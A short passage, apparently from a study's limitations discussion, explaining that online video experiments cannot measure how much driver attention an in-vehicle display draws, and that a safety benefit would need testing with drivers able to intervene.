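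The online experiments can't show how much attention the display takes. The control group saw speed and steering so that both groups would have a similar mental workload, and participants answered after the video had stopped, with nothing else to do. At 50 km/h, a driver who looks at a screen for two seconds travels about 28 metres. The display makes driving safer only if the better predictions prevent more crashes than those glances cause, and testing that would require drivers who can intervene.
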